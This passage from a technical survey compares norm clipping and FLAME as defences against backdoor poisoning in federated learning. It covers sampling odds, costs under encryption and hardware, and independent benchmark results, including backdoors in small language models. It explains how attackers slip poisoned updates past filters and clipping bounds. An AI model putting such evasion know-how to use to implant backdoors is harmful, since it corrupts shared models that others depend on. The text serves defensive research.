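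| Attackers in the population | 10 clients per round | 30 clients per round | 100 clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16% | almost never | almost never |
| 25% | 7.8% | 0.27% | almost never |
| 40% | 36.7% | 17.5% | 2.7% |

If 25% of all clients are attackers and the server picks 100 clients at random each round, attackers make up at least half of those picked in about one round in 15 million. With ten clients per round, this happens in 7.8% of rounds, or about one in 13. If the ten are picked from a population of only 100, the figure falls slightly, to 6.7%, because each attacker the server picks leaves fewer to pick from.

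The 7.8% is made up of 5.8% of rounds with exactly five attackers and 2.0% with six or more. With five, any group of six that the filter forms must include at least one attacker. With six or more, the group can consist entirely of attackers.

Uneven data make the margin smaller. Suppose another 10% of clients are honest but have such unusual data that their updates lie far from the rest, leaving 65% who are both honest and typical. If each round samples ten clients, fewer than six will be honest and typical in about 25% of rounds. The filter must then admit an attacker or an unusual client to reach its minimum of six. It may admit only unusual honest clients, so attackers do not get through in all of these rounds.

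The FLAME paper tests changing numbers of clients per round, but its setup could not produce an attacker majority. Each round drew between 60 and 90 clients from a population of 100 that included 25 attackers. Even if all 25 had appeared in a round of 60, they would have made up only 42% of it.

A server operator can avoid most such rounds by picking more clients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* proves that, over $T$ rounds, the attackers' share stays at or below a chosen limit $\alpha$ in every round with probability at least $p$ if

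$$n \ge \frac{1}{D(\alpha,\beta)}\ln\frac{T}{1-p}, \qquad D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ must be greater than $\beta$ and less than one half. With $\alpha$ just under one half, about 25 clients per round are enough for a probability of 99% over 1,000 rounds if 10% of the population are attackers. The number rises to about 85 with 25% attackers and about 575 with 40%. Fewer clients may also be enough, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

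Picking hundreds of clients is easy in a phone network but impossible in a group of ten hospitals. If all ten hospitals take part in every round, however, there is no sampling risk, and the remaining risk is that five of them are compromised.

### What one lost round does

Suppose six of ten clients are attackers and all send the same change $d$. The distance between their updates is zero, so the filter keeps them and rejects the four honest clients. The median norm is then $\|d\|$, so clipping leaves the six updates unchanged. Their average is $d$, so the new global model is $G + d$ plus a little noise, and the attackers have replaced the model without boosting their updates.

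Norm clipping's limit of $kM/n$ rises steadily with the number of attackers, with no such threshold at one half. With ten clients and $M = 3$, six attackers can move the model by at most 1.8. This is nearly enough for a backdoor that needs a change of 2, so clipping isn't safe in such a round either. But if the backdoor needed a change of 20, clipping would still limit the attackers to 1.8, while FLAME would let them make the whole change at once.

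FLAME keeps no record of earlier rounds, so it can't detect a lost round afterwards or undo it. Honest clients start the next round from the poisoned model, and the server measures their updates from that model, so a filter that compares updates can't detect the backdoor. The backdoor lasts until honest training or accumulated noise removes it, which can take many rounds. With 25% attackers and ten clients per round, a round with six or more attackers occurs about once every 50 rounds on average.

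FLAME's filter has no memory of earlier rounds, which also protects honest clients. Dou and colleagues point out that permanently removing every client that a detector flags could exclude honest ones. If FLAME's filter wrongly rejected a random 43% of the remaining honest clients in each round and the server banned them permanently, fewer than one in 200 honest clients would remain after ten rounds.

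## What the defences cost to run, and whether they can run on encrypted updates

If the server can read every update, both defences run on the server and add no work for clients within a round. Norm clipping takes negligible computation. FLAME takes more because it compares every pair of clients, and this comparison becomes very slow if the server has to do it without reading the updates.

### Counting the operations

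The word-prediction model in *FLGUARD* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the FLAME paper, is a useful example for comparing the two defences. It has about 20 million weights and was trained with 100 clients in each round.

Finding the norm of one update with $p$ weights takes $p$ multiplications. For $n$ clients it takes $np$, and shortening the long updates takes at most $np$ more. FLAME also needs these norms, but its filter needs the dot product of every pair of updates as well. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each dot product takes $p$ multiplications. The ratio of the filter's multiplications to those for the norms is therefore

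$$\frac{n(n-1)\,p/2}{np} = \frac{n-1}{2}.$$

The size of the model cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the number of clients. The table is for a model with 20 million 32-bit weights.

| Clients per round | Pairs | Multiplications for norms | Multiplications for pairs | Storage for all updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 2 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 8 GB |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ | 80 GB |
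| 6,500 | 21 million | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 520 GB |

The last row matches the minimum number of phones per round in Google's training of its British English keyboard model, although that model may have been smaller.

With a fixed bound, the server can clip each update when it arrives, add it to a running total and delete it. It needs memory for only two vectors, or 160 MB, however many clients take part. FLAME has to keep every update until the last one arrives, because it can't select which clients to admit before then. Clipping to the median norm of the current round also requires storing every update, since the server needs all the norms before it can clip any update. The adaptive method of Andrew and colleagues avoids this by using a bound from earlier rounds.

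FLAME's calculations are manageable with 100 clients. Li and colleagues, who built a hardware version called FLAIRS, report that FLAME took about 2.62 seconds to combine 50 unencrypted updates to the photograph classifier. Comparing every pair of updates in that test required about 3.3 billion multiplications. At the same speed, a round of the word-prediction model would take about 80 seconds with 100 clients and more than two hours with 1,000. Better software could reduce these times considerably, because all the dot products can be computed as one large matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast.

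FLAME can also lengthen training. Nguyen and colleagues measured an average of 1.67 extra rounds across six types of household device, or ten extra rounds in total. In each extra round, every chosen client must download the model, train it and send back an update. For the word-prediction model with 100 clients, that would mean about 16 GB of traffic per round, which could easily use more resources than running the filter. The most extra rounds in any of the six tests was four, which would be negligible in the 5,000 rounds they give for the word-prediction model. But the tests used a much smaller model, so the delay for word prediction could be longer.

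### What the sum conceals

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, which hides the information both defences need. Suppose three clients send (3, 4), (4, 3) and the boosted update (90, 120). The server receives only (97, 127), which has a norm of about 160. With a clipping bound of 5, the sum of three updates should have a norm of at most 15, so the server can tell that at least one client exceeded the bound but not which one.

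Clipping the sum would make things worse for the honest clients. If the server clipped it to norm 15, the attacker's part would still have norm 14, while the honest updates would keep less than a tenth of their length. Clipping each update separately would have cut the attacker's update to norm 5 and left the honest ones unchanged.

A client can prove to the server that its update is short enough, but it can't prove anything about that update's cosine distance from another client's update, which it has never seen. Norm clipping can therefore work with a single server and a proof from each client, while FLAME needs a way to compute on several clients' hidden updates together.

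### Proving that a hidden update is short

*RoFL* describes a system of such proofs. Each client first rounds its weights to whole numbers and sends a commitment to each one. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because the server can't read the number inside and the client can't change it later. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* explains the kind that RoFL builds on, which has the form

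$$C = g^{w}h^{r}.$$

Here $w$ is the number, $r$ is a random number that hides it, and $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a group in which nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponents. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them:

$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1}\cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2} = g^{w_1+w_2}h^{r_1+r_2}.$$

The server can therefore check that the total it receives matches the committed updates without opening any of them.

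The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server check that a statement is true without learning anything else. To bound the l2 norm, the client commits to the square of every weight and proves that each square lies within a permitted range. The server can combine these commitments into one commitment to their sum, the squared norm, and the client proves that the squared norm is at most $M^2$.

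The limits on individual squares are necessary because the arithmetic wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Suppose it wrapped around at 100 and the limit on the squared norm was 50. The update (9, 8) has squares of 81 and 64, which add up to 145, but the system would compute 45 and accept the update.

RoFL also supports a simpler proof that no weight in an update exceeds a limit $B$. This is a poor substitute for clipping in a large model. With 20 million weights, an update within the limit can have a norm of up to $B\sqrt{20{,}000{,}000}$, or about $4{,}500B$. To guarantee a norm of at most 5, $B$ would have to be about 0.001, and an honest client would break the limit by changing one weight by 0.002.

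Honest clients have to clip their own updates before proving that the updates are within the bound, because neither proof shortens an update. The server discards any update without a valid proof. Against attackers who know the bound, discarding works as well as clipping. The server has to choose the bound before clients create their proofs. In RoFL, it can estimate the bound by training on public data or use a method based on the median.

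Clients do part of the computing for these proofs. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a type of zero-knowledge proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* explains that the time needed to create and check a proof grows in proportion to the number of weights. Going from the photograph classifier to the word-prediction model would make the proof only slightly longer but take about seven times as much computing.

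Short proofs don't reduce the total size of the commitments, because each weight needs its own commitment. In a common elliptic-curve system, a commitment takes 32 bytes, compared with four for an ordinary weight. Without compression, each client would send at least 640 MB of commitments for the 20 million weights and at least another 640 MB for their squares. A hospital could manage this, but it would be a heavy load for a phone.

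*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (Yordanov, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes timings for AlphaFL, a later system that checks norms with two servers. With 100,000 weights per update, AlphaFL took 2.24 seconds for ten clients and 8.76 seconds for 40. These figures are only a rough guide to how long norm checks take. The thesis also calls the measured system "Alpha-SA", so the runs may have covered secure aggregation without the norm checks. AlphaFL also took less time for 50 clients (5.81 seconds) than for 40, so at least one of the measurements is probably unreliable.

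Even a perfect proof that an update's norm is within the limit gives the server only the same guarantee as ordinary clipping, so backdoors that work within the limit would pass the check.

### Running FLAME on two servers

Nguyen and colleagues also designed private FLAME, which splits the calculation between two servers. Neither server can read the updates unless the two share their data, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest that competing companies could run the servers.

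Each client splits every weight into two random-looking numbers, called secret shares, and sends one to each server. If the arithmetic wraps around at 100, a client could split a weight of 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107 and wrap around to 7. Neither share on its own reveals anything about the weight.

To add two hidden numbers, each server simply adds its own shares. Multiplication requires the servers to communicate. Suppose they hold shares of two hidden numbers, $x$ and $y$. They also hold shares of two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and of their product, $c = ab$, all prepared in advance. The servers reveal the differences $e = x - a$ and $f = y - b$ to each other, which is safe because neither knows $a$ or $b$. The product is then

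$$xy = c + eb + fa + ef,$$

and each server can compute its own share of the right-hand side. For example, if $x = 7$, $y = 5$, $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, then $e = 4$ and $f = 3$, and the sum is $6 + 8 + 9 + 12 = 35$.

The servers need one multiplication of this kind for each weight in each pair of updates. They switch to garbled circuits for division, square roots and clustering. In a garbled circuit, one server encrypts a network of logic gates and the other evaluates it without learning the values.

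Building HDBSCAN's spanning tree on encrypted updates would be too slow, so private FLAME uses DBSCAN, which needs a fixed maximum distance between neighbours. The servers run a binary search over distances until one cluster contains exactly $n/2 + 1$ of the $n$ clients. With 100 clients, private FLAME therefore admits 51 and rejects 49, even if all 100 are honest. The ordinary version seems to have admitted between 55 and 58 in its designers' tests.

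Nguyen and colleagues found that this change caused a negligible loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the private filter caught all the poisoned updates, while the ordinary one let a few through. However, the private filter reveals to the servers which clients it rejected.

Another weakness of the procedure in *FLGUARD* is that it takes the median norm of only the admitted updates, so 26 attackers among the 51 admitted clients could set the clipping bound as high as they liked. The later version of FLAME fixes this by including the rejected clients' norms in the median.

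Private FLAME took 22,082 seconds, or just over six hours, to combine one round of updates to the word-prediction model from 100 clients. Nguyen and colleagues consider this acceptable because phones are often offline, so a server has to wait for their updates anyway. But that delay is hard to accept for a model that trains for 5,000 rounds, because the servers alone would need about three and a half years.

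The photograph classifier is more manageable. With 50 clients, a round took 766 seconds, so 100 rounds would take about 21 hours. But the two servers in these tests were on a fast local network, with a round-trip delay of 0.2 milliseconds. Servers run by competing companies would probably be much further apart, which would slow calculations that need many exchanges.

### Protecting against servers that cheat

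Private FLAME assumes that both servers follow the procedure, even if they try to learn about the clients' data. A dishonest server could alter its shares and change the result. Yordanov built a version that detects this tampering.

It uses a protocol called SPDZ2k, which attaches a secret check value to every hidden number. For a number $x$, the servers also hold shares of $\alpha x$, but neither server knows the key $\alpha$. A server that changes its share of $x$ must guess the key to change its share of $\alpha x$ to match. With the thesis's 64-bit security setting, the chance of success is less than one in 10¹⁹.

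The table shows the results for updates with 100,000 weights.

| Clients | Total time (seconds) | Time for comparing pairs (seconds) | Data sent (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 24.3 | 14.8 | 3.1 |
| 40 | 38.7 | 27.0 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 55.0 | 41.1 | 8.3 |

Comparing pairs of updates took less than a quarter of the time with ten clients, but with 50 it took three quarters of the time and produced 97% of the data traffic. With 300,000 weights, only the run with ten clients finished, and it took 19.4 seconds. Yordanov ran everything on one laptop with 32 GB of memory and simulated the network, so real servers could handle more.

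A model with 100,000 weights is 1/27 the size of the photograph classifier and 1/200 the size of the word-prediction model. If traffic kept growing at the same rate, comparing pairs of updates from 100 clients for the word-prediction model would require about 6.4 terabytes of traffic per round.

The published times also leave out some of the work. SPDZ2k needs a large supply of random numbers like $a$, $b$ and $c$, and producing them in advance is the most demanding part of the protocol. Yordanov measured this preparation only for the random numbers used in FLAME's noise. The 55 seconds therefore exclude the time needed to produce the other random numbers, and a full round would take longer.

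The program seems to do about twice as many comparisons as it needs to. At every size tested, its traffic for comparing pairs is almost exactly 32 bytes × $n^2$ × the number of weights, where $n$ is the number of clients. This suggests that it compares each pair of clients twice and each client with itself. With 50 clients, comparing each pair only once would cut the number of comparisons from 2,500 to 1,225 without changing the result.

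Yordanov suggests comparing only a sample of pairs or selected layers of the model to reduce computation further. If attackers knew which layers were selected, they could try to place the backdoor in the others.

In the same system, two servers could clip hidden updates to the median in about a fifth of the time they need for FLAME. For 50 clients, calculating the norms, finding the median and shortening the updates took 2.6 seconds and required sending about 0.26 GB. Loading the clients' updates, which either defence would need, took another 8.4 seconds.

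Clustering with 50 clients took 0.05 seconds in Yordanov's version, compared with about 42 seconds in the original private FLAME, according to figures from Li and colleagues. The likely reason is that Yordanov's version uses a distance chosen beforehand and skips the binary search. If so, someone would have to find a suitable distance for each task, which is the problem HDBSCAN was meant to solve.

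Yordanov measured only speed and traffic, and relied on the original FLAME tests for evidence that the defence stops backdoors. His version also changes the noise. For each weight, it adds up 12 random numbers between 0 and 1 and subtracts 6, which gives an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then scales the result. This is close to Gaussian noise but is never more than six standard deviations from zero. The difference is unlikely to matter much for backdoors, but the change to the clustering could, and would need testing.

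Yordanov also tried a faster version that reveals every norm and cosine distance to the servers. It saved only two seconds out of 55 because the servers still had to calculate the distances secretly before revealing them. The servers would also learn which clients have similar data. If one client shared its own update with a server, that server would know the angle between that update and every other one. Yordanov concludes that the saving isn't worth the loss of privacy, which seems right.

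### Using protected hardware

FLAIRS keeps updates secret without splitting them between servers. It runs FLAME on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular calculation. The chip works inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the server's other software can't read. Before sending its model, each client checks that the chip contains the expected program, then encrypts the model so that only the protected area can decrypt it.

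Inside this area, FLAME can work on ordinary numbers, so it runs far faster than it would with secure computation. The table compares the time for one round.

| Task | Clients | Private FLAME on two servers (seconds) | FLAIRS (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 10 | 108 | 0.08 |
| Network traffic | 50 | 269 | 0.71 |
| Network traffic | 100 | 877 | 3.04 |
| Photographs | 10 | 135 | 0.26 |
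| Photographs | 50 | 766 | 1.51 |

Li and colleagues report that, for 50 clients on photographs, FLAIRS was more than 506 times as fast as private FLAME. It was only about 1.7 times as fast as ordinary FLAME, which took 2.62 seconds and does not protect the updates. Its main advantage is therefore that it adds privacy without slowing FLAME down. The FLAIRS times include the chip's calculations and the transfer of data to it, but apparently not decrypting the clients' models first.

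FLAIRS does many comparisons at once, which Li and colleagues say makes the time to compute cosine distances grow in proportion to the number of clients instead of its square. Their measurements support this only for small groups. On photographs, going from ten to 50 clients increased the time about sixfold, which is close to proportional. On network traffic, going from 50 to 100 clients increased it more than fourfold, as expected if time grows with the number of pairs. The chip can do only a limited number of comparisons at once, so with more clients it has to do them in batches. Several chips could share the work, but the total number of multiplications would stay the same.

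FLAIRS also assumes a stronger attacker than private FLAME does, because whoever runs the server can deviate from the procedure and control the server's ordinary software. But clients have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the system that checks the chip's program. Li and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the machine, so clients also have to trust anyone with physical access to it.

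## What independent comparisons find, and why they disagree

Researchers who test their own attack or defence have more reason to tune it well than to tune its rivals well. Two studies avoid most of this problem because neither promotes an attack or defence of its own. Dao and colleagues built BackFed to run published attacks and defences under the same conditions, and *SoK* tests several defences and whether splitting a trigger among attackers makes a backdoor stronger. However, three of BackFed's four authors, Dung Thuy Nguyen, Khoa Doan and Kok-Seng Wong, have a stake in one of the attacks it includes, IBA, which they helped to design.

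In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed both the attack used in their tests and a competing defence, and let the attackers see every honest update before sending their own. A real attacker is unlikely to know that much, so their results are best read as a worst case.

### Three studies of one network

All three studies trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which makes their results easier to compare. The table gives backdoor and main-task accuracy in percent. A dash marks a figure the study doesn't report.

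| Study and attack | Attackers | Length of attack | Clipping bound | No defence | Clipping | FLAME | Main task: clipping / FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues, fixed pattern, boosted | 10 of 100 | 1 round | – | 99.4 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Dao and colleagues, fixed pattern | 10 of 100 | 300 rounds | – | 58.2 | 48.9 | 84.2 | – |
| Dao and colleagues, split pattern | 10 of 100 | 300 rounds | – | 37.8 | 9.5 | 49.6 | – |
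| Dao and colleagues, edge-case | 10 of 100 | 300 rounds | – | 46.6 | 46.8 | 58.0 | – |
| Dao and colleagues, A3FL | 10 of 100 | 300 rounds | – | 96.9 | 90.0 | 99.6 | – |
| *SoK*, fixed pattern | 4 of 100 | 200 rounds | 4.8, plus noise | 87.0 | 71.5 | 27.7 | 86.6 / 81.5 |
| *SoK*, split pattern | 4 of 100 | 200 rounds | 4.8, plus noise | 86.4 | 60.7 | 8.8 | – |
| Fenaux and colleagues | 1 of 20 | – | – | 99.6 | 90.5 | – | 87.9 / – |
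| Fenaux and colleagues | 2 of 20 | – | – | – | – | 55.6 | – / 82.2 |
| Fenaux and colleagues | 8 of 20 | – | – | 99.99 | 99.97 | 98.3 | 86.3 / 80.1 |

The studies largely agree that clipping stops a boosted attack made in a single round but usually does little against attackers who send updates of ordinary length round after round. In BackFed's tests on FEMNIST, clipping cut the success rate of a one-round attack from 87.6% to 0.5%, but a repeated fixed-pattern attack had a success rate of 65.2% without a defence and 66.9% with clipping.

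Backdoor accuracy was higher with FLAME than without it for all four repeated attacks in BackFed's table, but in *SoK*, FLAME cut the backdoor's success by more than two thirds.

### How many poisoned updates got in

Much of this disagreement comes from how many poisoned updates were included in the average. BackFed averaged one attacker per round for 300 rounds, or about 300 poisoned updates. With the fixed pattern, FLAME rejected only 11.5% of them, so about 265 got through. In *SoK*, four attackers sent about 80 updates over 200 rounds, and FLAME admitted 21.8% of them, or about 17. The attackers in BackFed got roughly 15 times as many updates past the filter.

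The attackers' training may explain why the filter caught so many more of them in *SoK* than in BackFed. In each round, the attackers in *SoK* made six passes over their data while honest clients made two, and Nguyen and colleagues built the filter to catch this kind of heavy training. The share of altered images can't explain the difference, since it was lower in *SoK* (five in every batch of 64) than in BackFed (20 in every 64).

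*SoK* also measured how the number of attackers affects backdoor accuracy when there is no defence. On ResNet-18, backdoor accuracy was 51.5% with one attacker among 100 clients and 87.0% with four. In a separate test with boosted updates, one attacker who sent four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of four attackers who sent one each. The number of poisoned updates therefore seems to matter more than the number of clients that send them.

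Results for the distributed backdoor attack differ widely between papers. On CIFAR-10, FLAME almost eliminated this backdoor in the original FLAME paper and greatly weakened it in *SoK*, but in BackFed the backdoor succeeded more often with FLAME than without it. Dao and colleagues attribute the attack's weakness without a defence to random client selection, because attackers holding different pieces of the trigger seldom take part together. But *SoK* also chose clients at random and its attack worked well, so random selection can't be the whole reason.

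It is hard to say which of the two later tests is closer to the original. *SoK* checked how 15 papers set up this attack and found that the FLAME paper doesn't report how many attackers there were, whether they had a guaranteed place, or whether they boosted their updates.

### What a score near zero or 100 can mean

A low attack score under a defence is informative only if the attack works without the defence. In BackFed, the split-pattern attack on FEMNIST scored 0.2% under both clipping and plain averaging, so the result is not evidence that clipping stopped it.

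High scores need a similar check, against the trigger's score on a clean model. IBA and A3FL design a trigger to suit the current model, and Dao and colleagues found that such a trigger could score up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attackers had sent any poisoned updates, because it exploited a weakness the model already had. Defences that only filter or shorten updates can't remove that part of the score. IBA reached 100% under both clipping and FLAME, but without its score on a clean model we can't tell how much of this the poisoned updates added.

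Results also depend on when backdoor accuracy is measured. BackFed reports both the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack and the highest value in any round. For clipping against the fixed pattern, these are 48.9% and 59.4%. Robust learning rate, a defence that reverses the server's step for weights on which too few clients agree, has an average of 11.3% and a maximum of 100%, so a paper could present it as a success or a total failure depending on which figure it used.

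Backdoors also fade at different speeds once attackers leave. In *SoK*, backdoor accuracy for the undefended fixed-pattern attack fell from 87.0% to 53.2% after 100 rounds of honest training. In BackFed, a similar backdoor stayed above 50% for 263 rounds without a defence and for 127 rounds under clipping. Clipping roughly halved the backdoor's lifetime, although it had lowered backdoor accuracy by only nine points during the attack. Dao and colleagues found that a high server learning rate let attackers implant the backdoor faster but also let honest clients erase it faster afterwards.

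An average can hide how reliably an attack works. When four attackers in *SoK* split a trigger on MNIST without any defence, mean backdoor accuracy over five runs was 36.0%, with a standard deviation of 49.2 points, which means the attack worked almost perfectly in some runs and hardly at all in others. A single run could therefore have suggested either that the attack succeeds or that it fails.

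Starting from a trained model affects both scores. Dao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 2,000 rounds without attackers, then for another 300 with the defence on, before starting the attack. *SoK* started from a model trained for up to 450 rounds. A late start helps the attackers, as it does in model replacement, and can also hide how much a defence lowers accuracy. A clipping bound so tight that the model cannot change would leave a trained model accurate but prevent a new one from learning. Dao and colleagues therefore measured main-task accuracy separately, on models trained from scratch with each defence. On FEMNIST, clipping lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, slightly less than FLAME did.

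### Bounds, noise and code

*SoK* set each clipping bound to the median length of honest updates over 300 rounds without attackers. The bound ranged 44-fold, from 0.14 for the smallest network on MNIST to 6.3 for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. Papers that use the same bound on different networks or datasets may therefore be testing very different defences.

The study added noise after clipping, and the amount also varied. The table compares three tasks, with four attackers using the full trigger.

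| Task | Clipping bound | Noise per weight, as a share of the bound | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, clipping with noise | Backdoor accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.185 | 2.7% | 92.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.425 | 1.2% | 94.4% | 66.2% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.791 | 0.01% | 87.0% | 71.5% | 27.7% |

Relative to the bound, the noise on MNIST was about 260 times as large as on CIFAR-10, where more noise reduced main-task accuracy too much. The first row therefore isn't evidence that clipping alone stops the attack. Noise doesn't fully explain the results either, because the backdoor survived on Fashion-MNIST with over 100 times as much relative noise as on CIFAR-10.

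Noise may also explain part of FLAME's better result on CIFAR-10. If the researchers used the published constant of $\lambda = 0.001$ and the median norm stayed near 4.8, FLAME added noise of about 0.005 to each weight, ten times as much as the clipping defence added. FLAME's main-task accuracy was five points lower, which fits this explanation. The real difference in noise was probably less than tenfold, since noise of 0.005 lowered the clipping defence's accuracy by 16 points in a trial. A study would have to add the same amount of noise to both defences to separate the effect of FLAME's filter from that of its noise.

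BackFed's published code includes its clipping bound $M$ and $\lambda$, but Fenaux and colleagues state neither value in their paper. They claim that one attacker among 20 can break clipping at any bound loose enough to be usable. Clipping limits that attacker's contribution to $M/20$ per round, so the claim is difficult to judge without knowing $M$ or the number of rounds.

Errors in the code may also account for some disagreements. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin used the same data to train and test the backdoor, which would make it look more reliable than it is, and that 3DFed's code miscalculated the distances used by one of the defences 3DFed was reported to beat. Their complaint about A3FL is less convincing. They say its code is wrong to let normalised pixel values range from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, but a common way to normalise images, subtracting the mean and dividing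 by the standard deviation, gives CIFAR-10 pixels values between about −2 and 2.

Dao and colleagues admit that their own version of FLAME could contain mistakes. Against the fixed pattern, their filter caught 69.4% of poisoned updates on FEMNIST but only 11.5% on CIFAR-10. The datasets differ in many ways, but the networks also differ, and the one for CIFAR-10 uses batch normalisation. If its stored statistics made up 90% of an update's squared norm, even rotating all the other weights by 90 degrees would change the cosine distance by only 0.1. The filter would then mostly compare the clients' image statistics. The paper doesn't say whether the filter excludes the stored statistics.

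*SoK* shows that an error in this detail can make a defence look much better or much worse than it is. Another defence, FLTrust, compares updates with one that the server computes from its own clean data. It admitted about 26% of poisoned updates when these statistics were included in the defences' calculations, and about 60% when they were removed.

### Attackers who know everything

The attack by Fenaux and colleagues tests two assumptions. Against clipping, it makes every update as long as the limit allows. Against FLAME, it keeps poisoned updates close in direction to those the filter accepts, which tests whether such updates can still carry a strong backdoor.

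Clipping failed with one attacker among 20 clients, and FLAME failed with two. But FLAME's failure with two attackers was partial, since backdoor accuracy averaged 55.6% over three runs and the study counts a defence as broken above 50%. FLAME failed much more clearly with eight attackers, still a minority of the clients, when backdoor accuracy reached 98.3%.

It took more attackers to break FLAME in two other settings: four when clients' CIFAR-10 data were non-IID, and eight on MNIST. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that MNIST's small network leaves less room to hide a backdoor. The non-IID result is more surprising, because uneven data should scatter the honest updates and make FLAME's filter less reliable. An attack designed to follow a tight group of honest updates may work less well when they are scattered, but the paper doesn't test this.

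They propose retraining the global model on a small set of clean images after the server applies FLAME. With eight attackers, this cut backdoor accuracy from 98.3% to 13.7% but also lowered main-task accuracy from 80.1% to 74.9%. Retraining after clipping helped less, and four attackers still reached 67.9% backdoor accuracy. The server needs 2,000 clean, labelled images, nearly as many as each client had. A hospital group might have them, but a keyboard company that has promised not to collect its users' messages would need another source of clean data.

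The result also relies on an argument that the best attack on FLAME alone is also the best attack on the combination. If that is wrong, an attacker who trains specifically to survive the retraining might do better.

### One client with five chances

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, tested their own attack with a far weaker attacker, who controlled a single client and knew nothing about the server's defence. The server picked 10% of the clients in each of the attack's 50 rounds, so the attacker would take part in five rounds on average. Qin and colleagues claim backdoor accuracies of 70% to 100% in most scenarios across 12 defences, two image datasets and two networks.

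How surprising this would be depends on the clipping bound. Suppose ten clients with equal weight take part in each round. With a bound of 1, five poisoned updates can together move the model by at most $5 \times 1/10 = 0.5$. The median honest update to ResNet-18 in *SoK* had a norm of 4.8, so one such update, unclipped, would move the model by 0.48. The whole attack can therefore move the model about as far as one unclipped honest update does in a single round. With a bound of 0.1, it can move the model a tenth as far.

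If a backdoor still worked nearly every time under the tighter bound, the most likely explanation would be that the trigger needed hardly any change to the model. This is plausible for DOPA, which adapts the trigger to several simulated versions of the model before poisoning any updates. Checking this requires testing the same trigger on a model that has received no poisoned updates. If the trigger worked 60% of the time on that model, as some adapted triggers did in BackFed, and 80% of the time on the poisoned model under clipping, the poisoned updates would have added only 20 percentage points.

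With so few opportunities, a result from one or two runs could also depend heavily on how often the server happened to pick the attacker. The server would pick the attacker at most twice in about one run in nine, and at least eight times in about one run in eight.

The result of testing FLAME under these conditions also depends on the minimum size of the group that the filter accepts. The published minimum is $n/2 + 1$, or six clients out of ten. The table compares this with a hypothetical minimum of $n - 2$, or eight out of ten.

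| | Minimum of six | Minimum of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Most clients the filter can reject | 4 | 2 |
| Honest clients needed to form a group without the one attacker | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Largest share of the average that one admitted attacker can have | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Attackers in the round that make it impossible to exclude them all | 5 | 3 |

The larger minimum protects more honest clients and gives an attacker who gets through less weight, but it also makes the attacker harder to exclude. If the data are very uneven and two honest clients send more unusual updates than the attacker, a filter that must keep eight clients will keep the attacker, while one that must keep only six may exclude it. High backdoor accuracy with a minimum of eight would therefore be evidence against that version of the filter, but only weak evidence against the published one.

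DOPA's main result is a good reason to doubt that an attacker needs many clients or many rounds. It is much weaker evidence about norm clipping or FLAME, because it gives one range for 12 defences and comes from the attack's designers. A fair test of FLAME would use the published minimum, and a fair test of clipping would set the bound from the lengths of honest updates and report how often the trigger works on a clean model.

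### Language models

All the defence results in these four studies come from image classifiers. Dao and colleagues also attacked two language models but report no runs of those models with clipping or FLAME. One model predicted the next word in Reddit posts. The other was ALBERT, a small pretrained language model that clients fine-tuned to judge whether tweets were positive or negative. Attackers controlled 10% of the clients and sent boosted updates for 200 rounds.

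Backdoor accuracy stayed above 95% on both models during the attack and for 200 rounds after it stopped. Main-task accuracy was little help in detecting the attack. ALBERT's fell by more than three points when the attack began, then gradually recovered while it continued. Because the attackers boosted their updates, clipping would be an obvious defence to try.

ALBERT has fewer than 20 million weights and large language models have billions, so even a successful defence of ALBERT would be little evidence that the same defence works on them. *SoK* lists text triggers in federated instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow requests, as an open problem. Fenaux and colleagues also leave text to future work. These studies therefore don't show whether either defence protects the federated fine-tuning of a large language model.

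FLAME's settings would probably need to change for a model with billions of weights. The length of FLAME's noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. At $\lambda = 0.001$, it is about 3 times the clipping bound for a model with 10 million weights, but 84 times the bound for one with 7 billion. For the larger model, the server would also have to store 28 GB for each client's update at 32 bits per weight, or 2.8 TB for 100 clients.

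Clients can avoid much of this by training a small set of added weights, called adapters, and leaving the original model unchanged. With 10 million adapter weights, noise and storage would be similar to those for models researchers have already tested. But each adapter weight may affect the output more than a weight in an ordinary network, so a clipping bound or noise level that is safe for an image classifier may not be safe for an adapter.
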